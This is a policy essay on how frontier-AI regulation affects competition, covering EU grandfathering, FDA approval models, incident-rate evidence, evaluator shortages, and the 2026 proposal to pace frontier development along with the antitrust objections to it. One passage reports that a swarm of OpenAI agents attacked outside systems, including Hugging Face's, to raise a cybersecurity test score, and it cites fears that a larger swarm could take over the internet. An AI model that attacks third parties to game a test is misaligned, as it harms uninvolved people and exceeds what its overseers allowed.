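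The EU's rules could discourage small entrants that American state laws would not affect. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million on the same assumptions, and a start-up that does so has systemic-risk duties whatever its revenue. It must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. If these duties cost even $2 million a year, that would be a seventh of the cost of the training run.

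Delay could be more expensive than paperwork, because a model loses value quickly as better ones appear. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for official approval, whereas new e-cigarettes need FDA review first. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would be a more serious barrier. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would require government testing before release for any developer above a compute threshold. An established company could keep selling its older models while it waited, but a newcomer might have nothing to sell.

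### The EU's extra time for older models

The AI Act includes a conventional form of grandfathering. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers whose models were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. A developer that entered later has to comply from its first release. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, so for a year it can penalise a newcomer while an incumbent still has time to make its older models comply.

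CSIS lists three models that exceed 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three came out before the cut-off date, so the extra time went to companies already at the frontier. If these companies withdraw an old model before August 2027, they may never have to complete the work for it.

Even so, the advantage is probably small, because a leading AI model may face serious competition within months, whereas a cigarette brand can sell for decades. New models receive no extra time, so an incumbent has to build the required procedures for its latest products anyway, and applying them to an old model then costs less. The exemption is worth most where old models keep customers who want a low price or have built software around them.

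The EU's treatment of updates could make its grace period for older models more valuable. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a company's further development of its own model after the large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer could keep improving a model from early 2025 and argue that it still has until August 2027 to comply. California, by contrast, requires a new report for any substantially modified frontier model. But the EU advantage ends on a fixed date, and a developer that relied on an ageing base model for two years would risk falling behind.

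Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million at the prices above. Most start-ups that adapt an existing model will use far less.

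## Whether a strict risk tolerance favours developers with a track record

The American frontier laws let developers release a model without official approval. If a law set a risk tolerance and enforced it before release, a regulator would have to decide whether each new model was safe enough. That decision may be easier when the regulator already knows the company.

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models an industry in which all firms have the same political influence and make equally good products. Larger and older firms still get better decisions from the regulator in this model, even if nobody lobbies for it.

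### A regulator that fears visible mistakes

Carpenter had the FDA's drug reviews in mind. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, it takes the blame, and withdrawing the drug later does not restore the agency's reputation. The Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002) quotes him as saying that approvals take a long time because the agency "doesn’t want to make visible mistakes".

In the model, each drug has a danger μ, the number of people it would harm in a given period, which the regulator cannot see. The regulator starts with the average danger of new drugs, m, and the variance around that average, s. It then watches clinical trials. If the trials have shown a total harm of x by time t, and σ² measures how much chance affects the results, the regulator's estimate of the danger and its remaining uncertainty are

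μ̂ = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

S = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

As the trials go on, the estimate μ̂ depends less on the average drug and more on this drug's own results, and the uncertainty S shrinks. The regulator also gains a benefit, A, from approval, because patients and companies press for new drugs. If the regulator learned nothing by waiting, it would approve once μ̂ fell to δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. But it does learn by waiting, and it learns more when S is large, so it requires a lower estimate when it is less certain.

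Carpenter then let companies differ in how careful they are, so that a drug's danger depends partly on the drug and partly on its maker. The regulator learns about a company from every drug the company submits. It therefore starts a familiar company's next review with less uncertainty and tends to finish sooner.

A simplified example shows how much a track record can matter. Suppose the regulator approves a safe-looking drug once the variance of its estimate falls to 0.2, which is a precision (1 divided by the variance) of 5. Each month of trials adds 1 to the precision. Differences between makers contribute a variance of 1, unless the regulator knows the company perfectly, in which case they contribute none.

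| Variance between one maker's drugs | Months of trials, familiar maker | Months of trials, unknown maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 4.8 |

When a maker's drugs are much alike, a company unknown to the regulator waits four times as long for approval as a known one. Knowing the maker hardly helps the regulator judge a new drug if the maker's drugs differ widely. Likewise, the value of an AI developer's track record depends on how similar its systems are to one another.

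Carpenter proved that a familiar company with a somewhat below-average safety record can win approval sooner than an unfamiliar one whose drug performs identically in trials. This holds only up to a point, and it becomes less likely as the review gets longer and the drug's own results count for more. Delay also uses up a larger share of a small company's money. A start-up with $50 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a month, for example, spends 60 percent of its money during a six-month review.

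In the model, the first drug to treat a disease also has an advantage. Carpenter assumed that patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a treatment that works for them. If the first drug helps 60 percent of patients, a second that would help 70 percent matters politically only to the 40 percent still waiting, and it would help 70 percent of those, or 28 percent of all patients. The regulator therefore gains less than half as much from approving the better drug, before accounting for other drugs in development. He pointed to AIDS patients, who protested at the FDA to get drugs approved but at the New York Stock Exchange about the price.

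### The evidence from drug and device reviews

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these ideas on 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including those it never approved. Large companies had an advantage. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of applications from the companies with the highest sales, but only 15 percent of those from small companies.

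Familiarity explained between 30 and 55 percent of this gap. A company with about six more past applications than another could expect approval three months sooner. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the analysis included past applications. Foreign companies, which US law bars from giving directly to American campaigns, got approval about two months faster than domestic ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones. Neither result is what one would expect if established American firms had captured the agency.

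The study was still a weak test of capture. It used lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 for the whole period. Companies may use their influence earlier, while the FDA is supervising clinical trials, and the study did not cover drugs that companies gave up before applying. A count of past applications might also measure how good a company has become at writing them. Carpenter and colleagues thought this less likely because long-established firms did no better, but acknowledged that the point was not settled.

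The advantage of familiarity fell by about half after 1992, when Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. A regulator with more staff may rely less on what it remembers about the applicant, but the study did not test this explanation.

The evidence that the FDA favours the first drug for a disease was mixed in this study, because the effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for broad types of disease. A larger study, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker and colleagues, 2010), found the effect consistently among 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Review took 3.6 months longer, on average, with each increase of one standard deviation in a drug's place in the queue (on a logarithmic scale). Characteristics of the disease explained the pattern better than characteristics of the company, which again counts against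 capture. The finding does not show that the FDA protects old firms, because an early entrant here is the first company to treat a particular disease, and that company may be new.

Medical devices show the reverse. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than later ones. That delay costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference. The first device went through review before anyone had settled what it had to prove, and approvals came much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device.

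Small companies were less often pioneers, perhaps because they lacked the money to wait, so they did not necessarily gain from this. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Parker Rogers, adds that loosening the approval rules for devices can help small firms and those with less regulatory experience. Cato generally favours deregulation, but the finding fits Carpenter's model.

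### What a clean record can prove

A numerical risk tolerance makes the value of a track record easy to calculate. Suppose a regulator measures the rate of serious incidents per deployment-month, meaning one customer using a model for one month. If the true rate is p, the chance of N deployment-months without an incident is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For large N, this rate is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

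A leading developer with 1,000 incident-free deployment-months can show that its incident rate is below about 0.3 percent a month, while a newcomer with 10 can show only that its rate is below about 30 percent (26 percent by the exact formula). The newcomer's model may be as safe or safer, but it has had little time to go wrong.

| Highest rate allowed per month | Clean deployment-months needed | Leader with 1,000 | Newcomer with 10 |
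|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | Passes | Passes |
| 1% | 300 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Fails | Fails |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | Fails | Fails |

The leader passes alone only when the tolerance is between 0.3 and 30 percent. Similarly, in the four-firm example, a moderate compliance cost protected the incumbents but a very high one did not.

At a tolerance of 1 percent, the leader would pass even with four incidents in 1,000 deployment-months, since that record supports a rate below about 0.9 percent. A newcomer with no incidents would still fail, much as an unknown drug company can wait longer for approval than a familiar one with a poor record. The newcomer needs 290 more deployment-months to qualify, but it cannot sell its model until it does. A regulator could solve this with a supervised pilot. Twenty customers using the model for 15 months would supply 300 deployment-months,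 though the model would probably be out of date by then.

No developer's record is enough to show that it meets a tolerance of one in a million. A developer with 1,000 customers would need 250 years without an incident. The regulator would then have to reject every new model or accept some other kind of evidence. If it rejected every new model but left the old ones on sale, it would protect the companies already selling them, as the tobacco law protected existing cigarettes.

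### How much an old record reveals about a new model

The calculation assumes someone notices every incident. If a developer's monitoring catches only half of them, a clean record supports an upper limit of 6/N instead of 3/N, or 0.6 percent for the leader. If it catches one in ten, the leader's limit rises to 3 percent, and it fails the 1 percent test as well. Missed incidents are a serious problem for AI because a criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to report it.

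The rule of three also treats each deployment-month as an independent trial, but a thousand customers who use the same model for a month all depend on the same safeguards. If nobody has yet found a way around those safeguards, every customer has a clean month, and all of them may be exposed once somebody does. The leader's record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the number of deployment-months suggests.

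The most important reason for doubt is that the record may not apply to the model under review. An older model may have caused no disaster because it wasn't capable of causing one, in which case its history is little evidence about a successor that is. This is like the second row of the drug example, where one maker's products differ so much that familiarity saves almost no time. Some things carry over, such as how well a company protects its systems and whether it reports problems honestly. A careful regulator would give credit for those and test the new model afresh.

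A regulator that fears blame might weigh the evidence less carefully. If a familiar company's AI model causes harm, officials can point to the company's years of good conduct. They would find it harder to defend having trusted an unknown company. Carpenter's model assumes that the regulator learns rationally, so it leaves out this fear of blame, which would add to the established developer's advantage.

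### Staff, security and scarce evaluators

A developer without a long record has to rely on tests and safety analysis, whose cost is mostly fixed. For example, developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess each model fully before putting it on the market, using evaluations that other researchers could reproduce and whose results hold outside the laboratory. They must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they have two days to report it, so somebody must always be on call.

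Security is a similar expense. The Code's list of attackers includes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Keeping such a group out is no easier for a small company. Anthropic proposes scaling security to the harm that could follow if a model were stolen, which would lower the expense for a newcomer with a less dangerous model but not for one that had caught up with the leaders.

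Independent evaluators are harder to get, because even a developer with enough money may not find them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the Code requires outside evaluation only as far as developers can find qualified assessors, and that there may be too few. Anthropic also accepts that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators often have limited time, information and access to the model. It recommends more access but warns that providing it could strain the developers' own staff. That strain would be worse in a company with a small safety team.

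Suppose four qualified teams can each complete six model evaluations a year. If five leading developers each release four models a year and book ahead, they take 20 of the 24 places, and all other developers compete for the remaining four. The shortage would delay newcomers even if the evaluators charged everyone the same fee. Stricter tolerances would worsen the shortage, because each evaluation would take longer.

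The rules can ease the shortage of evaluators or make it worse. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, support for new ones, and random assignment of the best-rated ones in high-stakes cases. Anthropic proposes random assignment to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but it would also make it harder for leading developers to reserve the good ones. Anthropic also suggests exploring licences, which could keep out incompetent firms but could also keep the number of evaluators low, as Stigler expected of occupational licensing.

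According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code exempts developers from the outside evaluation requirement if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. This keeps a shortage of evaluators from shutting out newcomers, but it leaves some models without any outside check.

### Comparison with a model already judged safe

If a developer can demonstrate that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already shown to comply, the Code also exempts it from using independent evaluators and from publishing a summary of its report on the new model. The comparison depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks.

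Any signatory can use this route in principle, but in practice it suits a company that already has a model on the market, because the comparison requires detailed knowledge of both models. An established developer has the test results, training details and incident reports for its own earlier models. A newcomer usually knows only what a rival has published about its closed model, and the rival has no reason to share more. An open-weight model is a more promising reference because a newcomer can run and test it directly.

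However, the shortcut does little for a leader's most important releases, because a model clearly more capable than any before it has no adequate reference model and must go through the whole process. The shortcut therefore favours modest updates by established developers and, where the reference model is open, newcomers who are catching up.

Anthropic's framework contains a similar asymmetry. It would require a developer to publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, when the model is materially more capable than any covered model that developer has deployed before. An established developer could release a second model of equal ability and equally strong safeguards without a new card. A newcomer would presumably need a card for its first covered model, even if that model were weaker than both. One extra document is a small burden for a company large enough to fall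 under the framework, but the comparison with a developer's own earlier models would matter much more if it determined which models needed approval.

### Burdens that fall on the leaders

A risk tolerance limits how much danger a model may pose, and the most capable models are usually the most dangerous. A newcomer whose model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon can show this with a fairly short set of tests and needs no track record. A leading developer whose model could give such help has to prove that its safeguards will hold against people trying to defeat them, which is much harder. The Code likewise calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

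Leading developers also have more chances to fail in public. If every model has an incident rate of 0.2 percent a month, a developer with 1,000 deployment-months can expect two incidents, while a newcomer with 10 will almost certainly have none. A regulator that reacts to headlines instead of calculating rates will therefore be harder on the leader, even though both have the same incident rate.

Later developers can also learn from the leaders' work. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability may have to invent the test for it and persuade the regulator that the test is sound, as the makers of pioneering devices had to, but those that follow can start from the published method. The Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets them draw on published research and incident databases. It also provides simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies,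 including start-ups, to comply, and may exempt them from some reporting.

Scores on a shared test may no longer mean much if its questions end up in a model's training data. Some tests for biological or cyber risks are too dangerous to publish in full, so a newcomer may need a government or an evaluator to run them.

A strict risk tolerance is most likely to favour established developers when safety must be proved through an operating record, or when a newcomer's model is already as capable as theirs. It favours them least when a standard test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A newcomer that hopes to compete at the frontier will usually be at a disadvantage, because it needs a model too capable to be cleared by such a test and has no operating record to offer instead.

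*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier AI, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large compute threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model once the results satisfied every requirement.

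Agreeing on the requirements case by case would suit a technology that changes quickly, but it would also favour companies that had been through the process before and knew what the regulator would accept. Publishing the requirements from earlier approvals would reduce that advantage, as the guidelines for medical devices did. Having to get permission before training could be especially hard on a start-up that had already rented its chips and had to pay for them while it waited.

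*Certified Safe* lists the burden on American innovation among the main challenges and recommends research into ways to reduce it. One way would be to subsidise small applicants. If proving a model safe cost $10 million, an $8 million grant would leave a start-up with $2 million to pay, and the model would still undergo the full set of tests. The grant would not shorten the wait for an evaluator or give the start-up 290 deployment-months of experience, so a government that wanted new firms to have a real chance would also have to train more evaluators and allow supervised pilots.

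## Agreements to slow frontier development and the cartel objection

A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to competitors that do not. In September 2026 the head of a leading developer proposed that frontier companies slow down together. Critics replied that the companies wanted to form a cartel, a group of firms that limits competition among its members for their own profit.

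### The proposal to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

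Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

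Several rivals agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but said the details needed work (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should set its own safe pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving control of it to "a handful of entities".

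These positions only partly match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train models on, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. But if the plan simply froze the current ranking, the companies trailing Anthropic should have opposed it. Dave Karpf, a critic of the plan, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, yet OpenAI's Altman agreed to slow down. Altman may have shared Amodei's fears or preferred a secure second place to an expensive race.

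### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety is not a defence in itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

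An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law without mentioning prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Amodei wants to slow technology that he thinks endangers the public, not technology that would protect it, but his approach would also involve competitors agreeing on how fast to innovate.

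*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the leading companies that joint safety work would attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance. It also quotes OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. In June 2026, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested.

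Accounts differ on what the companies wanted from the government. Constantin describes a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without requiring governments to join the talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Talks alone would not produce the limits in Amodei's second step, which would require either permission for companies to agree on a pace or a law that set one.

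Senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Narrow exemptions can permit very different things. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats. That exemption, which Congress passed in 2015, still barred companies from fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging information about "future competitive planning". Under a similar AI law, one developer could warn another about a dangerous behaviour in its models, but the two probably could not agree on when to start their next training runs.

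Companies may not need an exemption for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. Lawfare's article adds that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Even with an American exemption, companies would still be exposed in Europe, because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

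Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The alleged victims include paid subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public statements by several executives in favour of a slowdown may not amount to one.

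### Why critics call it a cartel

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, writing on X that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. But he told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined developers. He also questioned METR's independence.

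Sacks is right that each company can lawfully slow down by itself. But if the two companies followed his advice literally and agreed not to build something, they would invite the kind of lawsuit that consumers filed a week later. Product liability also does too little to make a company careful when the possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth. If a company worth $60 billion caused $300 billion in damage, its victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses. Liability does have one advantage over an approval process: a new company does not have to satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything.

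FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety rules and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". The two requests do overlap, because if Congress limited the pace of development, companies would not need an exemption to agree on a limit themselves. But passing such a law could take years, and an exemption might allow a slowdown in the meantime.

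Critics with quite different politics made the charge. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) took up the demand that companies stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended so that they could form a cartel. In the liberal Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but proposed a way to structure safety talks between competitors until the federal government provides better leadership.

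Karpf's objection concerns trust more than antitrust law. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he praises Amodei for admitting that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Karpf's argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, because a sincere executive can still design a plan that suits his own company.

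Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so he evidently wanted the leaders to be able to slow down without losing ground. But a company could want that protection either because it wanted to preserve its profits or because it wanted to be careful and feared that less careful rivals would overtake it.

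### Prices, output and enforcement

Members of a slowdown agreement, like members of a cartel, are tempted to cheat, because an AI developer that broke the agreement could win customers from those that kept it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone involved would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by abandoning it. Unlike a successful price cartel, which makes its customers poorer, a successful slowdown might save people outside the agreement from a disaster.

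Amodei's proposal would not limit how many subscriptions a developer sells or what it charges, so companies could still compete on price. They would therefore be less likely to earn the kind of scarcity rents that oil refiners earned from import quotas. Customers could still lose, though, because the models they pay for would improve more slowly.

An agreement to slow down could also raise developers' profits by cutting their costs. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with the other three. If they all halve their spending, together they save $20 billion a year and may keep the same market shares. Their profits would rise even if prices stayed the same. Spending the savings on safety research would remove the extra profit, so outside evaluators could usefully check how the companies spent the money as well as how fast they trained.

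An agreement to slow frontier development, like one made for profit, is unlikely to last if members can break it without punishment. Amodei compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator such as METR cannot. Government enforcement would make a slowdown more durable, but the slowdown's effect on competition would then depend heavily on who wrote the rules.

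Some of the executives' own ideas would give established companies too much influence over newcomers. Musk has suggested that competitors review each new model for a week or two, because they have the expertise and an incentive to keep one another honest. But they also have an incentive to find reasons to delay a newcomer's product. Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and expects the industry would have to fund it. Its largest funders could press for tests that suit them, though government supervision would reduce that danger.

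### Whether followers could catch up

The cartel objection depends most on who has to slow down. If only the leading developers do, others can catch up, but a limit on everyone could preserve the current ranking.

Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and both now progress at the same speed. The table shows what would happen over six months under different rules, with progress counted in months at today's speed.

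| Rule | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap after six months | Time for the follower to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 months |
| Leader halves its speed, follower does not | 3 | 6 | 0 | None |
| Both halve their speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 months |
| Both stop where they are | 0 | 0 | 3 | Never, while the rule lasts |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | 0 | 3 | 0 | None |

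If only the leader slows down, it loses its lead within six months. That would be a strange aim for a cartel, which normally tries to stop outsiders from taking its members' customers. If a speed limit binds both the leader and the follower, the leader stays ahead, and the follower takes twice as long to reach any level the leader has reached. The leader doesn't necessarily earn more from its lead, because new levels also arrive half as often, but it can keep its position while spending less. A ceiling on ability, by contrast, lets followers catch up even though it applies to everyone.

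Followers would probably catch up more slowly than the table shows, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs. If half of a follower's progress depends on the leader's, a leader that halves its speed also slows the follower by a quarter, and closing the gap takes twelve months instead of six.

Amodei's second step would bind frontier companies in democratic countries. It would not bind Chinese developers, or an American start-up that had yet to reach the frontier. The start-up could catch up with the leaders, although the same limit on development speed might then prevent it from passing them. These terms would put the agreement's members at risk of losing their lead.

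The objection is stronger if the plan succeeds in full. The third step would seek to include China, whose government has good reason to distrust an agreement that would leave its companies permanently behind. China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the United States should keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation. The controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which could slow those companies without their consent. Amodei's stated reason for the controls is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but they would also protect American developers' lead.

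In the second essay, published in November, Amodei also calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. If the speed limits applied only at the frontier, developers behind it could catch up, but limits that required every developer to halve its rate of progress would preserve the current ranking.

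### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The company continued its smaller-scale research. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

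If the whole delay carried through to the next model's release, a follower three months behind could close half of the gap with Anthropic. The delay may weaken Anthropic's competitive position less than this suggests, because the company can use the time to improve its methods and can still sell its existing models. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, so the delay came too late to reduce the price it received. Still, the delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give up part of its lead even if its competitors do not promise to do the same.

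The safety benefit is harder to judge. If competitors keep training at full speed, dangerous capabilities may arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise, which is a weakness in Sacks's suggestion that companies slow down voluntarily. But what Anthropic learns during the six weeks could make its own next model safer.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some lawmakers want to go much further than Amodei, who considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems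 with certain "precursor" traits.

The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. If so, the leading developers would be the most likely to have to withdraw products, while companies with weaker models could keep selling theirs. If Congress instead grandfathered existing systems to make the bill easier to pass, the leaders could keep selling models that nobody else could lawfully build.

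The other provisions would affect competition differently. A ban on superintelligence alone would work like the ceiling in the table, letting followers catch up as the leaders approached the limit. A pause in all advanced development would keep every company where it stood until the pause ended. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could help followers if the leaders depend most on AI to build their next models, but it would hurt newcomers hoping to use the same method to make up for having fewer researchers.

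## What AI companies have lobbied for

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have mostly lobbied to soften proposed rules. OpenAI called for licensing in Washington months after asking officials in Brussels to treat its own systems more lightly. Anthropic has backed several safety laws, but in 2026 it circulated a draft federal bill that safety advocates thought too weak. The lobbying record is good evidence of what these companies wanted, but it isn't enough to prove regulatory capture.

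### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They compare the usual accusation of capture to a murder case. If a son argues bitterly with his father a few days before the father is murdered, the son is a suspect, but the argument alone is not enough to convict him. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out for decades, only comes close to meeting their standard. They accept that such a demanding test will miss some real capture, but think false diagnoses are now far more common.

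The public interest is hard to define for AI. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the intent of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when a company gets an agency to depart from its statute, but it doesn't help much when companies lobby over the statute itself, as they do with frontier AI.

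A rule can reasonably be said to serve the public if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting lost competition as a harm. People who accept this standard can still disagree about how likely an AI disaster is, and therefore about whether a particular amendment served the public.

### Licensing in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain capability level and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Microsoft endorsed licensing for the most capable models later that month. IBM's witness at the hearing opposed a new agency, and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies.

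The licensing requirement that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have protected it from competitors, which fits the theory that established companies seek regulation to keep rivals out. But Congress never adopted the proposal, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By then OpenAI had more competitors, including xAI and DeepSeek, and so had more to gain from a barrier. The change suggests either that keeping rivals out was not OpenAI's main aim in 2023 or that it had since become more concerned about delays to its own models than about keeping rivals out.

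Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents to show that OpenAI had sought weaker rules in Europe while publicly calling for stronger ones. In 2022 the company repeatedly argued that the EU's AI Act should not class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), a summary of Perrigo's story.

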